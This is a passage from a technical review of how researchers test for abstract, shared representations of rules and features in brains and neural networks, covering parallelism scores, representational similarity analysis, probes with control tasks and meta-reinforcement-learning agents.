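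Before the scan, the 96 volunteers practised four combinations for half an hour, and each of the 12 rules appeared in exactly one of the four. In the scanner they did all 64 combinations. They were right 84.2% of the time on the 60 new combinations and 87.7% on the practised ones, where guessing would give 25%. They did slightly better on new combinations that shared two rules with a practised one (84.9%) than on those that shared only one (83.5%). People could therefore recombine the rules straight away, though slightly less accurately than they performed practised combinations.

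To see whether the brain has a common code for a rule, Ito and colleagues computed a separate parallelism score (PS) for each type of rule. For example, one contrast within the logic rules is between "both" and "either". The sensory and motor rules can be combined in 16 ways, which gives 16 arrows from an "either" pattern to the matching "both" pattern. The score for this contrast is the average cosine between pairs of these arrows. The four logic rules give six such contrasts, and the PS for logic is the average of their scores. Unlike in the monkey study, the task fixes the pairing of conditions, so no search is needed. The researchers used activity from the roughly four seconds when the rules were on the screen, before any stimulus appeared.

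The regions with a significant PS for motor rules were mainly in the somatomotor cortex, which controls movement, and their average PS was 0.29. For logic rules, the regions were mostly in frontal and parietal areas, with an average of 0.22. For sensory rules, they were mostly in higher visual areas and a network involved in attention, with an average of 0.15. Ordinary decoding found information about the rules in these regions and in others where the PS was not significant.

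A cosine of 0.29 corresponds to an angle of about 73°, which is far from parallel. But noise pulls the cosine towards 0 by adding a random component to every arrow, and the volunteers encountered each combination in only two blocks of trials. The scores are good evidence that combinations share part of the code for a rule, but they don't show how large that part is.

### What pretraining changed

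The artificial networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and four outputs, one for each finger. Ito and colleagues first trained some of them on parts of the task. In single-rule pretraining, for example, a network learned to press the left middle button when that rule was active, or to report whether a stimulus was red. In two-rule pretraining, it learned to combine a sensory rule with a motor rule or a logic rule. They then tested the networks on all 64 full combinations without further training. Separately, they trained networks on four combinations, as they had done with the volunteers, and tested them on the rest.

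| Pretraining | Accuracy on all 64 combinations, with no training on them | Accuracy on new combinations after training on four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 29% |
| Single rules | 32% | 58% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% | 87% |
| Single rules, then pairs | 92% | – |
| People, for comparison | – | 84% |

All three kinds of pretraining raised the PS in the hidden layers, and pairs of rules raised it more than single rules did. During combined pretraining, a network's PS and its accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations directly helped the networks generalise. However, any two quantities that improve with training will be correlated, and the researchers did not alter the geometry of the representations to see whether accuracy changed. Combined pretraining also led to accuracy 21 percentage points higher than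 pairs alone, with no significant increase in PS, so PS does not explain that gain.

The networks also had an easier start than a brain does. Each rule had its own input unit, so going from "either" to "both" changed the input in the same way in every combination. The input was already a factorised code for the rules, and a layer that only computed weighted sums would have kept the arrows exactly parallel even before training, although the researchers added noise to the inputs when they measured PS. The experiment therefore shows how pretraining affects a code that starts out factorised, but not whether a network can build such a code from an input that isn't factorised.

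Ito and colleagues also compared where each type of rule had its highest PS in the brain and in a version of the network with three hidden layers. In the network, PS peaked in the first layer for sensory rules, the second for logic rules and the last two for motor rules. In the brain, the peaks were in sensory, association and motor areas respectively. Some similarity is to be expected, because any system that turns stimuli into button presses has to select a feature before it can apply the logic and choose a finger.

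A network could also generalise well without pretraining on the parts. After learning 60 of the combinations, it was right 96% of the time on the other four, though it needed up to 4.23 times as many training examples in total.

### Why many tasks produce a shared code

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) described each stimulus by five hidden variables, such as the colour and shape of a berry. They created the input by passing these variables through a network that deliberately scrambled them. Only about 4% of this network's units responded to any one stimulus, and each unit responded to particular combinations of values. A linear decoder could read the variables from this input, but a decoder trained on half of the range of stimuli did badly on the other half.

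They then trained a second network on several yes-or-no classifications at once. Each classification divided the five-dimensional space of hidden variables with a random flat boundary, so it usually depended on several variables. They measured success with a test almost the same as cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). They trained a decoder to make a new classification from the network's last hidden layer, using stimuli from one half of the space, and tested it on stimuli from the other half.

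When trained on one task, the network's activity collapsed onto a line and it discarded most of the other information. With two tasks, it kept mainly a two-dimensional code. The CCGP-like score passed 90% with eight tasks. In a stricter test, a decoder had to predict a variable's exact value in the half it had not been trained on. Its r² passed 0.8 with nine tasks, although the network had received only yes-or-no answers. When each task applied to only part of the space, it took 14 tasks to pass both thresholds.

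Johnston and Fusi explain this with a simplified version of the training loss:

L(x) = ½ Σᵢ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]ᵢ²

Here x holds the hidden variables, each row of A defines one task's boundary, r(x) is the activity in the last hidden layer, and W holds the output weights. The loss is lowest when the correct answers, sign(Ax), are weighted sums of the activity. Training therefore strengthens the part of the activity that varies in the same ways as the answers. The answers vary in roughly as many independent ways as there are tasks or variables, whichever is fewer. For example, the answers to twenty tasks over five variables are heavily correlated and vary in only about five independent ways. With enough tasks, the dominant part of the activity encodes the variables themselves.

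The explanation depends on the tasks having something in common. To test networks without this shared structure, Johnston and Fusi divided the space of variables into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to "yes" or "no". The answers to different grid tasks were nearly uncorrelated, and networks trained only on these tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code for the variables. But networks that learned 15 ordinary tasks kept a strongly abstract code even with more than 45 grid tasks added. They used the shared code for the ordinary tasks and added a smaller nonlinear component for the grid tasks.

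In some experiments, Johnston and Fusi trained networks on images to classify simple shapes by position and size, and chairs by position and rotation, but left some shapes and chairs out of training. Decoders trained on the familiar items could also classify the new ones. This result goes beyond the monkey recordings, where the held-out conditions were new only to the decoder. Results for the chairs were weaker on a finer test of exact values. An image-recognition network processed the images first, which helped the networks.

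Networks that learned from reward also formed abstract codes when trained on around ten tasks, although they learned the tasks less reliably. The digit network described earlier showed the same effect on a smaller scale, with just two classifications.

### The course of learning, solved exactly

In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) proved that a network at the lowest possible training loss has perfectly parallel directions in its last hidden layer. In practice, networks often fall short of this. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived what happens during training in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

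The data have two binary concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). In the linear network, a first layer of weights turns the input into internal activity, and a second turns that activity into the output. The equations become solvable under the assumptions that the second layer always has the best weights for the current activity and that the data keep the same structure when squares are swapped with circles or red with blue.

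The abstraction score, α, is the cosine between the arrow from circle to square among red items and the same arrow among blue items. It is thus the PS for a fixed pairing. The average activity for each of the four classes can be written as

μ(s, c) = G + sS + cC + scI

where s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is +1 for red and −1 for blue. G is the overall average, S is the effect of shape that both colours share, C is the effect of colour, and I is the interaction, the part of the shape effect that reverses with colour. The red arrow is 2(S + I) and the blue arrow is 2(S − I). Because S and I are at right angles under the symmetry assumption,

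α = (‖S‖² − ‖I‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖I‖²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = ‖I‖² / ‖S‖²

The codes for the bicycle and the car can be placed on this scale by replacing shape with context. The factorised code has no interaction, so α is 1. The conjunctive code has a shared part and an interaction of equal size, so α is 0. The inverted code has only the interaction, so α is −1.

Yang and colleagues show that the score at the end of training depends only on the value of ν in the inputs, νₓ, and in the targets, ν_y:

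α_final = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

The final score is about 0.70 for νₓ = 0.39 and ν_y = 0.08, values from one of their simulations. It is 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. A conjunctive input (νₓ = 1) therefore still leads to a factorised code when the targets treat shape and colour separately, which agrees with Johnston and Fusi's result. If the targets are also conjunctive, the final score is 0.

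When νₓν_y is below 1 and the score starts below its final value, the score overshoots that value and then comes back down. Smaller initial weights produce a higher peak, and with very small ones the score stays near 1 long enough to look permanent. The measured geometry may therefore depend on the network's initial weights and on when training stopped.

More layers raise the final score if the targets are more factorised than the inputs. But for two common types of nonlinear unit in very wide networks, Yang and colleagues proved that the nonlinear step never raises a positive score and usually lowers it. One of these types includes ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. With ReLU, the final score also depends more on the inputs. In the version they could solve, factorised targets guarantee a score of 1 only if νₓ is at most 1, so a conjunctive input is at the limit.

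### From parallel directions to a probe's errors

The same work includes a formula for how well a linear probe transfers. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using red items only, and the experimenter tests it on blue items. Its error rate is approximately

P(error) ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

where ‖u‖ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the noise along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two blue classes are a distance ‖u‖ apart, but only α‖u‖ apart along the direction that the probe reads. If ‖u‖ is four times σ, the error is about 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5, 50% for α = 0 and 98% for α = −1.

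The formula assumes that the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed and that its threshold lies halfway between the two blue classes. The second assumption can fail, as in the example where the car points moved up and the bicycle threshold no longer fitted. Placing the threshold correctly requires some data from the new condition, which an ordinary CCGP test does not use.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model whose weights Google has released. Their concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 pairs of words like "man" and "hombre". They took the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two words in each pair. The abstraction score for each direction was the mean cosine similarity over all 3,160 pairs of these differences.

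Because nonlinear steps should weaken abstraction, the researchers made the nonlinear step in the model's last block linear and measured the score again. It rose for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. Probes trained on 40 of the word pairs and tested on the other 40 improved from 94.4% to 95.3%. Only the French–Spanish probe got worse, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

The gain in accuracy is small, and it came from activity that the unmodified model never produces. For some concepts, such as English to Russian, a probe might also succeed by recognising the alphabet. At baseline, the mean cosine between differences was 0.207, which corresponds to an angle of about 78°, yet the probes were right 94% of the time. If the differences share one direction and otherwise vary independently, the average of 40 of them lies about 17° from that direction. A decoder trained on many entities can therefore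 transfer well even when the PS is low, as it was in the brain scans (0.15 to 0.29).

### Equal performance, different geometry

If the geometry depends on the starting point and the length of training, two learners could do a task equally well with different codes. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in two monkeys. On each trial, a picture signalled whether the monkey should look at the same target as on the previous trial ("stay") or switch to the other one ("shift"). A vertical grey rectangle and a yellow square meant "stay", and a horizontal grey rectangle and a purple square meant "shift", so the rule was independent of the picture's shape.

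The monkeys were equally accurate, but their recordings from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex differed. While the picture was on the screen, a decoder could read the rule in both monkeys. CCGP was high for shape and at chance for the rule in the first monkey, and the reverse in the second. A decoder trained on the rectangles could therefore read the rule from the squares in the second monkey but not in the first. The difference was partly in timing, because the rule also became abstract in the first monkey after the picture disappeared.

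The recordings led the researchers to re-examine the monkeys' behaviour. The first monkey's reaction times differed between rectangles and squares but not significantly between rules, while the second monkey's differed between rules but not significantly between shapes. These differences were small, and overall accuracy had not revealed them.

Two animals are too few to show what causes such a difference, so Fascianelli and colleagues trained 80 recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on the same task. They stopped training each network once it was right on at least 90% of the trials it completed. Networks that reached 90% quickly tended to have a higher CCGP for shape, which was already a separate feature of their input. Those that needed more training tended to have a higher CCGP for the rule (the correlation between training length and the advantage for shape was −0.48).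 Reaction times also correlated with the geometry, but less strongly (0.39). The second monkey had also needed more training than the first, which fits this pattern.

Accuracy on familiar conditions is therefore a poor guide to whether a network represents a rule separately from its cues. Finer measures of behaviour can help, but a reaction time that varies with the rule does not by itself establish a shared code, since two separate codes could both slow responses for "shift". A better behavioural test would be to introduce new pictures for the old rules. Fascianelli and colleagues expect that the second monkey would have learned the new pictures faster, but they did not run that experiment.

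## Networks whose computations are known in advance

Researchers apply these tests to brains because they do not know what code the brain uses, so they cannot independently check the results. With an artificial network, they can choose what it must compute, confirm that it gets new inputs right, and then see whether the tests describe it correctly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features equally well, but some features accounted for far more of the networks' internal activity than others.

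### Two features learned equally well

The simplest network had four hidden layers, took a list of binary inputs and had two outputs, one for each feature. The easy feature was the value of a single input, A. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

All the other inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent and each determined one output, so both mattered equally to the task. By the end of training, the network's outputs for both were perfectly accurate on lists outside its training data.

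The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They used a regression to predict the activity from the feature's value alone:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖φ(I) − φ̂(I)‖² / Σ ‖φ(I) − φ̄‖²

Here φ(I) is the activity on input I, φ̂(I) is the prediction and φ̄ is the average activity. In the perfect square formed by bicycle, car and traffic light, vehicle and context would each explain 50%. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports that in the trained network the easy feature explains over 50% and the hard one only around 5%.

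A plot of this activity along the two directions in which it varied most would show two clean clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

The network relied on the hard feature despite that feature's small share. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the activity predicted with the feature present and with it absent, and added multiples of this difference to the activity on each test input. Shifting the activity along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input, and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. The easy feature's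 direction had the corresponding effect. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one because its two values lay closer together.

### Where the gap comes from

Networks learn easy features sooner, so the gap could result from learning order. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

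Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To check whether exactly one of X and Y is on, for example, it can compute "X or Y, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate steps differ, so they leave different patterns in the hidden layers that the feature's final value does not capture. The researchers therefore gave each of the 16 possible combinations of W, X, Y and Z its own label and measured how much variance the labels explained together. A large gap remained if the network had learned both features at once. If it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher.

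Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance in the networks' representations than equally difficult ones present in half of them, though the networks computed both perfectly. The bias towards easy features has exceptions. ResNets, image networks with connections that skip layers, represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although they learned colour faster. Some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly.

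Two of the experiments show that whether structure or entities seem to dominate can depend on the layer a researcher examines. In one, image networks had to report the properties of one object and whether two other objects matched. The properties explained more variance than the relations at an intermediate stage, but the difference had almost disappeared by the last hidden layer. In the other, transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, answered questions about English sentences. The sentence's structure explained the most variance in the part that reads the sentence, but the identities of the nouns explained the most just before the output, possibly because a noun can take many values and most of the other features only two or three.

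### Effects on similarity analysis

As the example with the stretched vehicle axis showed, representational similarity analysis (RSA) is sensitive to these differences in variance, which here arise from ordinary training. RSA can also compare two networks by correlating their distance matrices. Lampinen and colleagues trained many networks on pairs of features and compared them this way. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance gave much the same result as Euclidean distance.

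*Representation biases* also compares networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. By their similarity scores, the two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only networks, which did not look especially similar even to each other. A researcher who relied on these scores to decide what the two-feature networks were computing would miss the hard feature.

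Decoders avoid part of this problem. The output layer reads the hard feature from the last hidden layer with a weighted sum, so a linear decoder can do the same, however little variance the feature explains. But the researcher must already know which feature to look for. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better similarity measure would solve the problem, because a measure that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal. They consider interventions stronger evidence, but note that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased tools, and that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the effect of another. They therefore recommend cataloguing the system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which behaviours the known features fail to explain. This is practical for a network with two outputs, but much harder for a brain or a language model.

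### Computing without a readable code

The follow-up also makes a more radical argument, based on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that, when decrypted, matches the result of the same step on the original data. This works for any calculation built from additions and multiplications. The computer therefore works systematically with quantities that no linear decoder or similarity matrix would reveal. A system could in principle apply one rule to every entity while its activity looked like a separate, arbitrary pattern for each one.

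A negative result on the tests therefore cannot prove that a network failed to learn the structure. However, the argument shows only that the tests could miss it. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which suggests that practical constraints push real systems towards simpler codes. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) gives the point about simple features as one reason to be cautious about similarity scores between brains and machines.

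Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when a network's task constrains its hidden activity in a simple case. A linear network with one hidden layer computes h = W₁x and then y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because Q cancels out. But the hidden activity becomes Qh, which can greatly change how similar the activity is for different inputs. They used this freedom, along with input directions that the task ignores, to arrange a network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant while the network still placed items correctly in a hierarchy. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they made the hidden activity for 1,024 images resemble a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

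Replacing h with Qh affects some tests more than others. Parallel vectors stay parallel under any linear map, so a perfectly factorised code keeps a parallelism score (PS) of 1. Its RSA scores can change, and so can its transfer accuracy, because Q can tilt the directions for vehicle and context towards each other.

Braun and colleagues then asked what would rule out such arbitrary codes. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs. Resistance to noise in the weights does, because such noise adds an expected error that grows with

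‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds all the inputs. The networks that minimise this sum all have the same similarity matrix, which is fully determined by the task's data. Training that favours small weights pushes networks in this direction, which may be why RSA often gives sensible results. But Braun and colleagues stress that this is a tendency of some training methods, and that researchers should not assume it without a reason.

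Even a much more limited change can alter the similarity matrix. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe four model neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90° apart. If all four preferred directions rotate by the same angle φ, a linear readout can still recover every direction perfectly. But the similarity between the responses to two stimuli 90° apart is sin φ cos φ, which rises from 0 at φ = 0° to 0.5 at φ = 45°. Two animals could therefore have different similarity matrices even if they used equally good versions of the same code.

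### Matching matrices from different features

RSA can also make systems look alike when they rely on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this for comparisons between image-classifying networks and the visual cortex in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*. They obtained high RSA scores between systems that classified objects in qualitatively different ways, because images that were close together on one feature were also close on another. They call this a second-order confound.

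Suppose one network responds only to an object's size and another only to its brightness. Four images have sizes of 0, 1, 5 and 6 and brightnesses of 0, 2, 10 and 12. Every difference in brightness is twice the difference in size, so the correlation between the two networks' distance matrices is 1, even though the networks respond to different properties. If the two middle images swap brightnesses, the correlation falls to about −0.37, although the networks are unchanged.

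Researchers can address this problem by choosing stimuli so that distances on one feature do not predict distances on the other. Dujmović and colleagues urge researchers to manipulate images with such hypotheses in mind, and Baram and colleagues chose their two graphs of objects in this way. This precaution protects only against the features that a researcher thinks of, and photographs of real objects differ in more ways than anyone can control for.

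### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

A probe can succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model's activity. Such a probe may simply learn that the pattern for "walk" goes with the label "verb". To measure this, they introduced control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label and use it wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so they reasoned that only the probe itself could learn them. The result is a score called selectivity:

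selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy on parts of speech. A probe's results depend on its own capacity as well as on the representations it is trained on.

Selectivity is related to shattering dimensionality (SD), since both depend on how well a decoder can read arbitrary groupings. In the conjunctive code for bicycle and car, a linear decoder can read any labelling of the four conditions, so selectivity for context is 0. This seems right, because the code shares nothing between the vehicles. However, selectivity is also 0 for the square with one raised corner, even though a decoder for context transfers perfectly from bicycle to car. A control task can show that a probe could have memorised its labels, but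 not whether it did. Testing on new entities is more direct, because labels memorised for particular words don't help the probe classify new ones.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticise the design of control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unknown words, which has little to do with language. They propose control functions instead, which alter the representation rather than the labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that reads out information through prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 percentage points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison,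 although the paper's other evidence suggested that it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success with random labels must come entirely from the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks and have refined them. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists later refinements, including measures of how complex a probe must be and tests of whether the model uses what the probe reads. Each of the paper's own probes is the difference between two average patterns, taken from separate data, so it has little capacity to memorise. The paper compares these probes with probes built from shuffled labels and with random directions, and scales each comparison by how much the control scores vary.

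### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another baseline keeps the labels but replaces the trained network with one of the same design whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead fish. The paper describes a probe that could read the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights, with better than trivial accuracy. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activity still depended on the words in each review, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

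The paper recommends testing a probe's score on the trained network against its scores on many random ones. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced other effects. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network to find where the information appears, or use a partly trained version to find when it appears.

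A linear decoder could read Lampinen and colleagues' easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Compared with that baseline, training seems to have added almost nothing, yet the intervention proved that the trained network used the feature. An untrained network is therefore a good check on claims about what training added, but not on claims about what the trained network uses. Even when a trained network beats the baseline, several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards as the deeper problem.

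### Transfer that works in only one direction

Brain-imaging researchers use the term cross-classification for training a decoder in one setting and testing it in another. *Multivariate cross-classification* (2015) reviews its use as a test of abstraction. The result can depend on which setting is used for training. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) is about this asymmetry. Two small changes to the bicycle and car example show how it can arise.

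In the first, the network has a factorised code, but the pictures of cars at red lights happen to be brighter than the rest. Their brightness adds 2 on a third axis, so B2 = (1, 1, 2), while the other three conditions have 0 on that axis. A decoder trained on the bicycle uses only the context axis and classifies both car conditions correctly. A decoder trained on the car relies mainly on brightness, so it classifies both bicycle pictures as a clear road because neither is bright.

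In the second, the code is a perfect square with nothing added, but the recordings from car trials are four times as noisy (σ = 1 rather than 0.25). If there are enough training trials to find the right direction, the formula that Yang and colleagues derived for a probe's errors gives the accuracies below.

| Case | Within bicycle | Within car | Bicycle to car | Car to bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
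| Brighter red lights for the car | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Noisier recordings for the car | 98% | 69% | 69% | 98% |

An asymmetry therefore does not mean that one code is more abstract than the other. Averaging the two directions, as cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) does, would give 75% in the case with the brighter pictures and hide the poor transfer to the bicycle. Reporting both directions, along with ordinary decoding within each set, avoids this. In the noisy case, transfer to the car equals decoding within the car, so nothing is lost in transfer. With the brighter pictures, transfer to the bicycle falls far below decoding within the bicycle, which suggests that the car decoder learned something that does not apply to the bicycle.

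Successful transfer in both directions can still be misleading. If the pictures of red lights were brighter for the bicycle too, both decoders would transfer perfectly even if the network responded only to brightness. To rule this out, an experimenter would need some dim pictures of red lights and some bright pictures of clear roads.

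## Reinforcement learning agents that meet new objects

In most experiments so far, the held-out conditions were new only to the decoder. In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow published a task for monkeys in which every problem uses objects the animal has never seen.

On each trial, Harlow showed a monkey two objects, one covering a well with food in it and the other covering an empty well. The food stayed with the same object for a fixed number of trials, while Harlow randomly varied which object was on the left. He then replaced both objects with unfamiliar ones. After a lot of practice, the monkeys guessed on the first trial with a new pair and chose correctly from then on. Only the rule carried over to new pairs: stay with an object that had food, and otherwise switch to the other one.

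In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on a version of this task. On each trial, the agent turned its view left or right across a simulated screen, first to a cross and then to one of two photographs. The correct photograph earned a reward of 1 and the wrong one a penalty of 1. Along with the current view, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights over many episodes, each with a new pair of photographs and up to ten trials.

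To test the agents, the researchers froze the weights and used photographs that had never appeared in training. From the second trial on, a successful agent always chose the rewarded photograph, whichever one it had tried first. With the best settings, 43% of training runs produced a successful agent for networks with two recurrent layers, and 26% for networks with one.

### Two memories for one rule

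Because the weights were frozen, the network's activity must have carried the information about which photograph paid. It could have done so in at least two ways. Suppose that each object X has a vector e(X) of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other objects. Let s be +1 if choosing X earned a reward and −1 if it did not. The agent could then remember

m = (e(X), s)

and choose X again if s is +1, or the other object if s is −1. This is a factorised code, in which the outcome has its own axis for all objects. But the agent could also remember

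m = s · e(X)

and choose the object whose vector has the larger dot product with m. After a reward, X scores 1 and the other object 0. After a penalty, X scores −1 and the other object still scores 0. The agent is right either way, and the method works for any new pair.

In this version, the direction that encodes the outcome depends on the object. Changing the outcome from penalty to reward shifts the activity by 2e(X), so the shifts for two different objects have a cosine of 0, and a decoder trained on one object performs at chance on another. The network applies the rule by comparing its memory with its current input, so an agent can apply the rule perfectly to new objects even though its parallelism score (PS) for the outcome is 0.

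### Units sorted by a memory gate

AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021), in *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*, looked for the rule inside an agent of this kind. They replaced the photographs with symbolic objects and the screen with a ring of 16 cells, of which the agent sees eight at a time. In each of six trials, the agent brings a cross to the centre of its view, then one of two objects. They trained the agent with 80 objects and tested it with another 20.

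Unlike in Harlow's experiment, a problem can return in a later episode, with the same two objects and the same winner. Each problem has its own random context vector, which lets the agent recognise it. At the end of an episode, the agent stores the state of its 256 recurrent units under this vector. If the problem returns, the stored state m comes back when the two objects first appear, and a "reinstatement gate" r controls how much of it enters each unit:

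cₜ = iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ + fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + rₜ ⊙ tanh(mₜ)

Here c is the state of the units, c̃ is new input, and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. The gates i and f, standard in this type of network, control how much new input enters and how much of the old state remains. The value of r sets how much of its stored value each unit gets back, from almost none when r is near 0 to almost all when r is near 1.

The researchers trained 50 agents and analysed the best 30. By the end of training, each unit's gate had a stable value that did not depend on the objects. About 25% of the units had a gate value of at least 0.9, and about 30% were below 0.1. AlKhamissi and colleagues call units with open gates "episodic", because they carry information about one particular problem, and units with closed gates "abstract", because they carry knowledge common to all problems.

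The researchers tested the labels "abstract" and "episodic" by setting groups of units to zero. Removing only the units with gates above 0.9 lowered performance on the first trial of a returning problem by 30%. Removing abstract units lowered this performance more gradually. The agent also took longer to find the cross as more abstract units were removed, whereas removing episodic units first had little effect until almost none were left.

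The 30% drop is good evidence that the open-gate units hold the identity of the winning object. The evidence for calling the closed-gate units "abstract" is weaker. A closed gate suggests only that the agent gains little from restoring the unit's old value. This would be true both of a unit that encodes the rule and of one that tracks the agent's current position, where an old value would do harm. Finding the cross is the same in every problem, but it isn't Harlow's rule. The rule matters on the second trial of a new problem, when the agent has to use the outcome of the first, and neither measure covers that trial. The paper also reports no comparison with removing the same number of units at random.

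### The missing test

The split between units is compatible with either form of memory. Telling the two forms apart requires a decoder trained on some objects and tested on others, which AlKhamissi and colleagues did not use. The decoder would also have to predict something other than whether the winning object is on the left, because the agent's output layer already computes a weighted sum of the activity to decide which way to turn. In an agent that always turns towards the winner, that sum gives the correct side for every object, so a decoder for the side would transfer to new objects whichever form of memory the agent used.

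A better variable to decode is whether the agent's first choice was rewarded. The experimenter would give the trained agent new problems and record its activity when it reaches the cross for the second time, just before the objects reappear. At that point, the agent cannot know which way it will have to turn. The experimenter would train the decoder on episodes in which the agent first chose one of ten test objects, and test it on episodes in which the agent first chose one of the other ten. The decoder would score 100% if m = (e(X), s) and 50% if m = s · e(X). An untrained network would be a useful baseline, because the agent receives the reward as an input and some trace of it might last for a few steps even without training.

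The experimenter could also use the same recordings to intervene on the agent. They would average the change in activity from penalty to reward over the first ten objects, then add that average to the activity after the agent has chosen one of the remaining objects and received a penalty. If the agent uses a shared code for the outcome, it should choose the losing object again. If it uses s · e(X), the average contains only the vectors of the first ten objects, so the agent should still switch.

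### Mice in changing layouts

Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, compared mice across problems. A mouse poked its nose into a lit initiation port and then chose between two other ports, A and B. During the recordings, one gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Once the mouse mostly chose the better port, the probabilities swapped. Each new problem had the same structure but a different layout of ports. Over ten problems, the mice adapted to the swaps faster and faster.

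The researchers then recorded 556 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of four mice and 345 in CA1, part of the hippocampus, in three others. Each mouse worked through three layouts per session. Port A stayed in place, but the initiation port and port B moved, and the initiation port of one layout became port B of another. The researchers could therefore separate a port's location from its role.

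A decoder trained to identify the trial stage in one layout and tested on another made different errors in the two areas. With prefrontal activity, it mostly confused A with B at the same stage, while with CA1 activity it tended to pick the stage that had used the same physical port in training. In a representational similarity analysis (RSA) that included several hypotheses in one regression, trial stage and outcome likewise influenced activity more in the prefrontal cortex, and the physical port influenced it more in CA1. CA1 activity for port A even changed between layouts, although the port's location and role stayed the same.

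These analyses cover only the variables that the researchers named. To compare the activity as a whole, they arranged the average activity in each problem as a matrix D, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment in the trial, and applied singular value decomposition:

D₁ = U₁ Σ₁ V₁ᵀ

Each column of U₁ describes a group of neurons that vary together, and the matching column of V₁ describes the group's time course. The diagonal matrix Σ₁ gives the strength of each pair. The researchers then measured how well these patterns from problem 1 explained the activity in problem 2.

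Suppose that in problem 1, neuron 1 fires with strength 2 at initiation and neuron 2 fires with strength 1 at the choice. In problem 2, neuron 2 fires with strength 2 at initiation and neuron 1 fires with strength 1 at the choice. The table shows the share of the summed squares that the strongest pattern from problem 1 explains in each problem, including when neurons and time courses have to match.

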